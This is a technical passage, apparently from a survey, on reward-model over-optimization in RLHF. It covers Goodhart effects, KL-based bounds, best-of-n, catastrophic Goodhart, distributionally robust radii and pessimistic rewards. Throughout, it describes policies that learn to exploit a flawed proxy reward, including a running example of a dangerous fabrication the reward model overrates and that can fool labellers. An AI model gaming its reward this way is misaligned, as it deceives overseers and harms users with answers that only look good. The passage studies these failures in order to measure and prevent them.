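Low disagreement doesn't show that a score is right, however, because models trained on the same comparisons from the same pretrained network tend to share mistakes. If all three score the exploit at 9.6, 10.1 and 10.3, the standard deviation is 0.36 and nothing looks wrong. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies still exploited spurious features that every member of the ensemble agreed on.

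Hidden-space distance can also improve while disagreement gets worse, as happened when Sahoo and colleagues trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at different strengths of the penalty β, then trained each against the average of three small reward models. The more strongly penalized policies wrote answers closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, yet the average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. This is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty, because with only three policies a perfect ordering in a given direction arises by chance one time in six.

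### Testing the reward model on fresh answers

The measurements so far are indirect because they don't test whether the reward model's scores are correct. A direct test requires new labels. At several points during training, developers sample pairs of answers from the current policy, ask people which answer is better, and count how often the reward model agrees. Ono and colleagues tracked accuracy this way, but used a stronger reward model instead of people to judge the answers.

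A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark is a poor substitute for measuring how far a policy has moved. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded that this accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or answer format changes, and that it may not match results when a policy trains against the reward model.

In the running example, the reward model correctly ranks 99.9% of pairs of different kinds of answer from the reference policy, 93% of those from the policy trained at β = 2, and 16% of those from the policy trained at β = 1. This fall doesn't tell developers when to stop, since the true reward has doubled at β = 2. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the reward model misranks two answers of similar quality or prefers a dangerous fabrication. It can also fall without any exploit, because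 an improving policy writes answers of more similar quality, which are harder to rank. And if the fabrication fools the labellers, they will agree with the reward model and the test will show no error.

### The distance at which the reward fails

The standard experiment on this question is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its models are now old and small, but later work still uses its design. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and used the rest for validation. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold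 score as the policies moved.

They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the system draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β_g · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β_g · log d)

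α and β_g are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β_g is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient β. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be accurate near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β_g). It returns to its starting value at d = α/β_g, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β_g − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. If the curves hold, a developer who moderately overshoots the peak loses only part of the gain.

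Larger proxies had smaller values of β_g, so the gold scores of policies optimized against them fell later and more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered little, and the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

If the proxy's error were random noise unrelated to the answers, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, half as fast if noise and gold score varied equally, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, that is, to the induced shift.

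### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n has a KL that anyone can calculate. Rank the reference policy's answers by proxy score and let q be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n draws falls at q with density n · q^(n−1), so the log ratio is log n + (n − 1) log q. Under the best-of-n distribution log q averages −1/n, which gives

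KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If several answers share a score, the KL is lower, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The density ratio never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each step starts from the previous step's policy, and Gao and colleagues found that its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can also move in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL without adding optimization. A small, targeted change, on the other hand, can alter behaviour with little increase in KL. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare optimization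 methods.

In the running example, the method can make a large difference, though in a different direction than in their experiments. Best-of-1,000 gives the exploit 9.5% of the time and a good answer otherwise, and its average true reward is 1.33. Its KL is 2.65 nats, well under the limit of 5.9 because many answers have equal scores. The optimal policy for β = 1.12 has the same KL, so a radius of 2.65 nats would admit both policies. However, the optimal policy gives the exploit 34% of the time, and its average true reward is −1.15.

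### More recent measurements

The same kind of curve fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful distance depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats away from one that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). The M comparisons impose a second limit, since a policy can't pick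 out good answers that nobody compared. Together the limits are

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, movement beyond 6.4 nats brings no further gain, and doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats to that figure.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, up to n = 8,192 (a KL divergence of 8.0 nats), and recorded the highest gold score. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak grew as √(log M), with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A curve in log M fitted that proxy's results almost equally well, so the experiment is better evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows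 √(log M). The theory explains why the gold score would level off better than why it would fall, because it assumes that answers nobody compared are of average quality, whereas answers that exploit the proxy are much worse. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning can move much further, reaching 27 to 45 nats in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. The last column of this table is the sample size that the exp(KL) rule requires.

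| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 answers | 5.9 | 370 |
| GPT-2 trained to write positive reviews (2025) | 6.8 | 860 |
| Best of 8,192 answers (2026) | 8.0 | 3,000 |
| Best of 60,000 answers (2022) | 10.0 | 22,000 |
| Reinforcement learning benchmark (2026) | 27 to 45 | 5 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of nats at which failure occurs depends on the proxy's size, its data and the method of optimization. No reweighting of labelled answers can reach the distances in the last row.

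### When the judge is also a model

Gold-reward experiments measure how well a small model imitates a larger one, but not how well the larger model matches what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match their intent. They also warn that reward models' errors are correlated, so the gold model is more likely than chance to overrate an answer that the proxy overrates.

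In one of their examples, the optimization found a wrong answer that the gold model scored higher than the right one. The question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The researchers point out that single questions are noisy.

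Such errors can hide over-optimization completely. Suppose the developers in the running example evaluate their policies with a gold model that scores the exploit at 1 instead of its true −5. The average gold score rises from 0.20 for the reference policy to 0.47 at β = 2 and 0.96 at β = 1, even though the true reward at β = 1 is −2.48. The gold model is also more likely to be wrong as the policy moves away from the reference policy, because it too learned from a limited set of answers.

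If the gold score, which comes from a stronger model, falls, the proxy has therefore probably failed. A steady rise is weaker evidence that the proxy works, because both models may be making the same mistake. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution against extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can measure the true reward without using a model as the judge. Sahoo and colleagues measured it as accuracy on GSM8K, where a program compares the final number with the known solution. But developers mostly need a learned reward for tasks where no such program exists, and the distance at which a proxy fails on arithmetic may not apply to those tasks.

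## Choosing the radius, and whether a fixed one can be enough

Developers who can measure how far a policy has moved still have to decide how much movement the ambiguity set should allow. Operations researchers have several standard ways to choose this radius, most of which are based on how far the data might lie from the distribution that produced them.

### Radii that allow for sampling error

Suppose developers want a set just large enough to give a 95% confidence interval for an average loss. In a chi-squared set of radius ρ, the worst case is the sample mean plus √ρ standard deviations. Reweighting the sample until its mean equals the true mean therefore takes a chi-squared distance of

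(true mean − sample mean)² / variance of the loss

In large samples, multiplying this by the sample size n gives the square of an approximately standard normal quantity. That square is below 3.84 in about 95% of samples, so a chi-squared radius of 3.84/n is the right size. For small movements, KL is about half of chi-squared, so the KL radius is 3.84/(2n), or about 0.0002 nats with 10,000 observations.

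Statisticians call this method empirical likelihood. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) extends it from averages to the best achievable value of a decision problem, and to any smooth f-divergence. The interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows, provided that only one decision is optimal. A one-sided limit on the loss uses 2.71 instead of 3.84. The radius doesn't depend on how many variables describe each observation, because the set only has to give a correct bound on one number.

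A Wasserstein set that must contain the whole true distribution needs a much larger radius. Guo gives the standard formula, which comes from results on how quickly a sample approaches its source. For N observations described by m numbers each, and a probability b of missing the true distribution, the radius is

( log(c₁/b) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2))

once N is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how heavy the distribution's tails are, and not on the data that the developers happened to collect. With ten numbers per observation, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, collecting 10,000 times as much data shrinks the radius by less than 1%.

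Blanchet and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for the smallest set that contains some distribution under which the truly best decision would be optimal. The set doesn't have to contain the true distribution, and the resulting error bounds don't get worse as the dimension grows.

### Radii chosen by testing or learned from data

Cross-validation chooses the radius without a formula. Developers hold back part of the data, solve the robust problem at several radii on the rest, and keep the radius whose decision does best on the held-back part. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion in a simulated purchasing problem. It selects the radius by how often the robust objective is a valid upper limit on cost, and re-optimizes the decision at every candidate radius. Its candidate radii don't shrink as data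 accumulate, because a larger sample doesn't correct a lasting error in the model.

Other methods predict the radius. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026), a model learns to predict a high quantile of the forecast error under current conditions. For the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. Guo then adds a conformal step, which corrects the predicted radius using cases held out from training. This works if future cases are similar enough to the held-out ones that their order wouldn't matter. In experiments on inventory, simulated portfolios and financial data, learned radii made the guarantees more reliable, but they weren't consistently smaller and didn't consistently improve decisions.

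All of these rules need examples of the shift they are meant to cover. Ordinary cross-validation scores every radius on data from the same source, so it gives no reason to choose a large one. A developer could take a quantile of the distances that policies moved in earlier training runs, but a run with a smaller β would move the policy further than any of them. In the running example, if the earlier runs all used β = 2, their policies would have moved 0.12 nats, while the next run, at β = 1, would move its policy 4.77 nats.

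Radii can also be set from an estimate of the shift. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets them from the estimated probability that each input feature will change between training and use, and its classifier kept performing well when those estimates were imprecise. These estimates require knowing how often, for example, a survey answer is miscoded or a sensor drifts, and nobody knows the equivalent probability for an exploit that has not been found.

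### The gap between the two scales

The policies that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning moved 27 to 45 nats, at least 140,000 times the 0.0002 nats that the 95% rule gives for 10,000 observations. The rule's radius is too small at any sample size. Even for a single observation, where the approximation behind the rule no longer holds, the radius is only 1.9 nats. Collecting more comparisons improves the reward model but shrinks the set, while the distance the policy moves depends on β and the length of training.

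Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the same point about DRO theory in general. Most of its guarantees require the radius to vanish as data accumulate, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting and not against a shift of substantial size. For a radius r that doesn't vanish, they bound the excess loss under the shifted distribution by three terms:

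L · (distance from the set to the shifted distribution) + (a penalty that grows with r) + (a remainder that doesn't depend on r)

Here L is the steepness of the loss, and the distance is Wasserstein. A larger radius reduces the first term and raises the second, so the best radius depends on how far the distribution will shift. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning under an arbitrary shift is generally impossible without some information about the shift's size or direction.

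### No ceiling when scores follow a normal distribution

Developers could ignore sampling error and simply pick a large radius. Whether any fixed number is large enough depends on how the proxy scores are distributed. The simplest case is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s under the reference policy. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(r/β), and the exponent of the new density is

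−(r − m)²/(2s²) + r/β

Completing the square turns this into −(r − m − s²/β)²/(2s²) plus a constant. The trained policy's scores therefore follow a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by s²/β. Two normal distributions with equal spread differ in KL by the squared difference of their means divided by 2s², so

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = s²/(2β²)

which grows without limit as β falls.

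| β | Movement (nats) | Rise in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 51s | 0.0002 | 0.02s |
| s | 0.5 | s |
| s/3 | 4.5 | 3s |
| s/10 | 50 | 10s |

A radius of 0.0002 nats covers only policies trained with a penalty strong enough that the average score rises by at most a fiftieth of a standard deviation. For any radius ρ, the policy leaves the set when β drops below s/√(2ρ).

Real policies choose among finitely many answers, so the distance they can move from the reference is at most the negative log of the reference probability of the top-scoring answer. This limit is 9.2 nats in the running example, but for long texts it is too high to be useful. A policy that always returned a particular 133-token string could be more than 1,300 nats from its reference.

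The running example shows what happens beyond the edge of a set. The highest exploit probability q that a KL ball of radius ρ allows solves

q · log(q/0.0001) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/0.9999) = ρ

At ρ = 0.5 this gives 8.6%, so developers who trained a reward model or a policy against every distribution in that ball would have prepared for the exploit only up to that rate. The policy trained at β = 1 gives the exploit 57% of the time. A ball of radius 4.77 nats would contain this policy, but it would also contain policies that give any other one-in-10,000 answer 59% of the time, and the developers would have to prepare for all of them.

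### Heavy-tailed scores

For some score distributions, even a small ball does not limit the average proxy reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any target M and any radius ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

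The construction takes a threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Those scores then contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability rose. If the tail is heavy, that log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives an average score of 1.5. Scores above a billion have a probability of 10⁻²⁷ and average 1.5 billion. A policy that produces them once in a million answers has an average score of about 1,500, but it is only 0.00005 nats from the original distribution, so even the tiny ball from the 95% rule contains it.

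Such a policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one answer in a million, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes while the proxy's average becomes very large. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that when scores are light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded average score. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true reward without limit.

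The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the written texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score but move 13 nats from the chat model, which almost never writes such a string.

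The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist inside the ball. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalized training is more likely to move far from the reference than to find a bad policy inside the ball. They consider the risk greater when developers hold KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score only by making rare exploits more extreme or by giving up quality. Bounding the proxy reward prevents the catastrophe, but it can misstate the goal if extreme outcomes matter, as in trading.

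In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later produced heavy tails deliberately by transforming the scores and attacking the reward model with adversarial tokens. They agree that common reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Heavy tails are therefore a risk for reward sources with weaknesses of this kind, but there is little evidence that they explain the over-optimization seen so far. Kwa and colleagues attribute this over-optimization to errors that depend on the quality of the answer. The running example is a case of this, since its scores never exceed 10 and the true reward still collapses.

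Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They rely on recent theorems, proved for particular families of distributions, in which the outcome depends on whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the true goal. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure the tail of the error. This argument doesn't rule out finding the breaking point by experiment, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold reward model, but it does apply to choosing a radius before training, when no such measurement exists.

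### A small average error and a large regret

Making the reward model very accurate may not avoid the problem, because accuracy is usually measured as the average error over the reference policy's answers, and a small average error doesn't ensure low regret. In the running example, the average error is 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015. The best policy under the true reward always gives good answers and earns 2, while the policy trained at β = 1 earns −2.48, a regret of 4.48.

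Making the exploit rarer only lowers the β at which the failure occurs. Training gives the exploit a weight of p · exp(10/β), where p is its reference probability, and this exceeds the weight of ordinary answers once β falls below about 10/log(1/p). For p = 0.0001, that threshold is 1.09. If p were 10,000 times smaller, the average error would be 0.00000015, but the exploit would still outweigh ordinary answers below about β = 0.54.

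A guarantee is possible if β stays fixed. The formula for π* implies that training can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp((highest score − lowest score)/β), so the average error under the trained policy is at most this factor times the average error under the reference policy. At β = 2 the factor is 148 and the limit is 0.22, close to the actual average error of 0.19. At β = 1 the factor is 22,000 and the limit is 33, which is too large to be useful. Lowering the limit to 0.1 at β = 1 would require an average error below 0.000005 under the reference policy.

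Best-of-n sampling multiplies probabilities by at most n, so it amplifies errors much less. Even so, the regret bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error on any answer, not its average error. The bound is an upper limit, so a large maximum error doesn't always produce large regret.

### Keeping the policy inside the ball

A good reply to these arguments is that if developers raise β or end training whenever KL(π ‖ π₀) reaches ρ, the KL ball of radius ρ contains the trained policy by construction. This holds even though the shift is induced and no confidence interval would have predicted it.

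The guarantee that follows comes from the same calculation as the worst case over a KL set. For any function e(y) and any price τ > 0, the highest possible value of E_π[e] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) is τ log E_π₀[exp(e/τ)]. Every policy therefore satisfies

E_π[e] ≤ τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ log E_π₀[exp(e/τ)]

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Let e(y) again be the amount by which the proxy overrates answer y. On average, the true reward is then at least the proxy reward minus the right-hand side, and developers can use whichever τ makes the right-hand side smallest.

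The bound takes a simple form if the error is sub-Gaussian. This means that exponential averages of its deviation from the mean, E_π₀[exp((e − average e)/τ)], are no larger than they would be for a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The inequality then becomes

E_π[e] ≤ E_π₀[e] + τ · KL + σ²/(2τ)

and setting τ = σ/√(2KL) gives

E_π[e] ≤ E_π₀[e] + σ · √(2 · KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit for the gain in reward. With σ = 0.5 and a cap of 4.5 nats, training can add at most 1.5 to the average overrating. If the proxy scores are normal with standard deviation s, their average rises by s√(2 · KL), so the true reward rises by at least (s − σ)√(2 · KL). If σ is smaller than s, moving the policy further is always better. Gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so reward models evidently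 don't meet these conditions.

In the running example, developers who knew the error exactly could calculate the following guarantees.

| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Highest possible average overrating at this KL | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 1.47 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.31 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4.77 | 6.12 | 8.87 | −2.75 | −2.48 |

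The bound is close to the true value at β = 1, because most of the policy's movement there was toward the exploit, as it would be in the worst case. The bound is more pessimistic at β = 2, where much of the movement was toward good answers.

But these figures depend on the exponential average E_π₀[exp(e/τ)], which rare answers dominate. At 4.77 nats the best τ is about 1.57, and 59% of the average comes from the one answer in 10,000 that is an exploit. If the 2,000 labelled answers miss the exploit, the estimated error is zero everywhere, and so is the estimated overrating at any KL. The ordinary standard deviation can't replace σ, because the standard deviation of the error here is 0.15, while the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 3.5.

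The average error alone gives no bound, because a rare enough error can be arbitrarily large without raising the average. As it gets larger and rarer, its contribution inside a KL ball grows without limit. Developers also need at least a cap on the error. With an average of 0.0015, a ball of 0.5 nats allows an average overrating of 1.3 if the cap is 15 and 6.7 if the cap is 100. Limits on chi-squared or Rényi divergence penalize large probability ratios more heavily, so they need weaker assumptions about the error.

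A fixed radius can be enough when it limits how far the policy moves and developers know something about the worst errors within it. The limit on movement matters most, but developers still have to decide how many nats to allow, which depends on the errors that don't appear in the labelled data.

### Sets that depend on the decision

A different approach lets the set change with the decision:

min over x, max over P in 𝒫(x), of E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)]

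The set 𝒫(x) now depends on x. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, studied such problems with sets based on moments, Wasserstein distance and f-divergences, among others. When the uncertain quantity takes finitely many values, they replace the inner maximum with a finite number of constraints. The resulting problem is often non-convex and needs global optimization methods. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) includes sets whose nominal mean and standard deviation depend on the decision, with a separate tolerance around each. For example, a shop could expect lower demand at a higher price and guard against a 10% error in that expectation.

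For a language model, the obvious choice is to centre the set on the current policy, as DRO-REBEL does, but this does not correct the errors in r̂. A set of reward functions could instead widen as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Wang and colleagues do this by using KL to determine the set's size.

### When the model of the shift is itself uncertain

In performative prediction, the data distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed model θ through a distribution map that nobody knows exactly. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, put a KL ball of radius ρ around the predicted D(θ) for every θ and minimize the worst-case loss. Their algorithm uses the dual for KL sets and alternates between improving θ and the dual variable τ. The centre moves with θ, unlike in ordinary DRO, so the radius only has to cover the error in the predicted shift. A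 model could shift its data a long way and still need only a small radius if developers had predicted the shift well.

Xue and Sun tested this on credit scoring, where applicants change their reported features to get a better score. They assumed one level of responsiveness and let the true level vary around it. Robust training gave a better worst case than ordinary performative training, and its potential advantage grew with the range of possible errors. In a second experiment they modelled only some of the features as responsive. The ordinary method did better when this was accurate, and the robust one did better when the error was moderate or large. To choose the radius, they list the maps they consider plausible and take the smallest radius that covers all of them at the solution, or they tune it on a few samples from the new environment. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via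 Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses a Wasserstein set around the data collected under the current model, so its radius mainly allows for sampling error.

Training against a reward model doesn't fit this framework neatly. Xue and Sun assume the loss is known, but here developers don't know it. They do know exactly how the policy maps to its outputs, because that map is the policy itself. One way to fit the problem into the framework is to treat people's judgments as part of the data. D(θ) is then the distribution of answer pairs together with the preferences that the reward model predicts, and the radius allows for errors in those predictions.

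In the running example, the distance between true and predicted judgments is 0.002 nats per comparison for pairs sampled from the reference policy and 4.4 for pairs from the policy trained at β = 1. The error in the map grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so a single radius for all θ would be far too large near the reference policy or far too small further away. Xue and Sun's guarantee still holds if the radius covers the error at the final policy, but developers need people's judgments on that policy's answers to check this.

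### A limit on loss at every distance

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced, does without a radius. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the change plainly: the decision-maker states an acceptable cost instead of the size of the set. Given a target T, the method looks for the decision x with the smallest k such that

E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)] ≤ T + k · d(P, P̂), for every distribution P

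where P̂ is the nominal distribution. The number k is the decision's fragility, the most that the loss can exceed the target per unit of distance. The target must be above the lowest loss achievable on the data, and *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) identifies conditions under which a solution then exists. DRO with radius ρ gives no guarantee for a distribution just outside the set. A satisficing guarantee weakens gradually with distance and never stops.

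With KL as the distance, the condition holds for every P exactly when k log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/k)] is at most T, by the Donsker-Varadhan inequality again. This leads to a useful reading of the KL penalty in RLHF. Take the reference policy as the nominal distribution, the overrating e as the loss, and k = β. Then every policy satisfies

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − T, where T = β log E_π₀[exp(e/β)]

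T doesn't depend on the policy, so the ordinary training objective minus a constant is a lower bound on the true reward at every distance, and training maximizes this bound. In the running example, the bound at β = 3 is 0.23, which is above the reference policy's true reward of 0.199. Developers who knew T could be sure before training that β = 3 would be an improvement, and the true reward there is 0.34. The bound is 0.01 at β = 2 and −4.4 at β = 1, so it couldn't guarantee an improvement at either value, although β = 2 gives a higher true reward than β = 3.

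Estimation is again the difficulty, because the estimate of T is zero for every β if the labelled sample contains no exploit. If the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, T is infinite for every β, and no finite k works. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses held-out data to convert a decision's fragility into an upper bound on the probability of missing the target, without assumptions about tails. For a trained policy, the held-out data would have to come from the policy's own answers.

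Li and colleagues compared DRO and satisficing when developers have partial knowledge of the shift. DRO did better when they knew the shift's size but not its direction, because they could set the radius directly from the size. Satisficing could do better when they knew the direction but underestimated the size by enough. In an inventory problem with rising demand, satisficing cost less than DRO when the size was badly underestimated and early orders were cheap. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO cost less when the size was overestimated.

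An induced shift looks more like the case that favours satisficing. Developers know its direction, since training moves probability towards high proxy scores, and they tend to underestimate its size. But Li and colleagues studied changes in demand that the decision didn't cause, with a known cost, whereas developers don't know the true reward.

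## Making the reward pessimistic

Limiting how far a policy moves does not correct errors in the proxy reward. Developers can also change the reward by scoring each answer at a low plausible value instead of the best estimate, which researchers call pessimism. How far to lower a score depends on how uncertain it is, so developers need to estimate the uncertainty for answers that nobody has labelled.

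### Why maximizing selects overestimates

Suppose people have rated ten answers to one prompt, and each rating equals the answer's true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Nine answers have a true reward of 1 and 100 ratings each. The tenth has a true reward of 0 and a single rating. Each answer's average rating is an unbiased estimate of its true reward, but a developer who picks the highest average will pick the tenth answer about one time in eight. When that happens, its rating averages 1.6, because only a large overestimate could have put it first. More ratings of the nine good answers wouldn't help, because the problem is the error in the tenth answer's single rating.

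If the developer subtracts two standard errors from each average (0.2 for the nine good answers and 2 for the tenth), they pick the tenth answer about once in 600 times.

This is the optimizer's curse again, and it gets worse as the number of candidate answers grows. If scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages 3.2 among 1,000 answers and 4.9 among a million. Reinforcement learning against a reward model searches a very large set of answers, most of which have few or no comparisons nearby.

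### When the data cover the best policy

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without letting it try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that pessimism makes the loss depend on how well the data cover the best policy. For a single decision the proof takes a few lines. Let Γ(y) be an amount that the error of r̂(y) doesn't exceed, for all answers at once. Train π̂ to maximize the average of r̂ − Γ, and let π_b be the best policy under the true reward r. Then

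E_{π_b}[r] ≤ E_{π_b}[r̂ + Γ]

E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ≥ E_{π_b}[r̂ − Γ]

The last inequality holds because π̂ maximizes r̂ − Γ. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

regret of π̂ ≤ 2 · E_{π_b}[Γ]

A policy trained on r̂ alone has the weaker bound E_{π_b}[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The second term is the uncertainty about the trained policy's own answers. Maximizing r̂ tends to make this term large, and pessimism removes it.

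Jin, Yang and Wang extend the result to sequences of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they set Γ in proportion to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ describes the decision and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data. The loss then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories if the data cover the best policy's path, even if they cover everything else badly. No method can do better in the worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

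This suits an induced shift, because the limit doesn't depend on where training takes the policy and needs no radius around the reference. In the running example, the best policy always gives good answers, and the labelled sample contains 200 of them. If each had a numerical rating with noise of 1, the average rating would be within about 0.17 of the true value with high confidence. The regret would then be at most 0.34, even though the reward model scores the exploit at 10.

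The only hard part is satisfying the condition on Γ, which must hold even for the exploit, whose error is 15 and which doesn't occur in the sample. Without an assumption that links labelled answers to unlabelled ones, the only safe Γ for an unlabelled answer is the full range of possible rewards, and the policy then avoids every kind of answer that nobody has labelled. In the theorem, the linear features provide this link. For a neural network, developers have to estimate Γ.

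With a KL penalty, a partial correction can still help. At β = 1, subtracting 4 from the exploit's score leaves it at 6, above a good answer's 2. But the exploit starts out so rare that it ends up as 2.4% of answers, and the average true reward is 0.76, compared with −2.48 without the correction.

### One formula for an uncertain reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the deduction from a DRO problem. They replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An adversary then replaces p with a less favourable Q and pays β for each nat of movement:

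r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

This minimum is the negative of the maximum of E_Q[−r] − β · KL(Q ‖ p), which is the priced problem behind the worst case over a KL set, with −r as the loss and β as the price τ. The solution found there gives

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The formula for π* multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β). With the robust reward r̃, this multiplier is exp(r̃/β) = 1/E_p[exp(−r/β)], the harmonic mean of the multipliers that the possible rewards would give separately. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest entries, so one plausible low reward can keep an answer's multiplier small.

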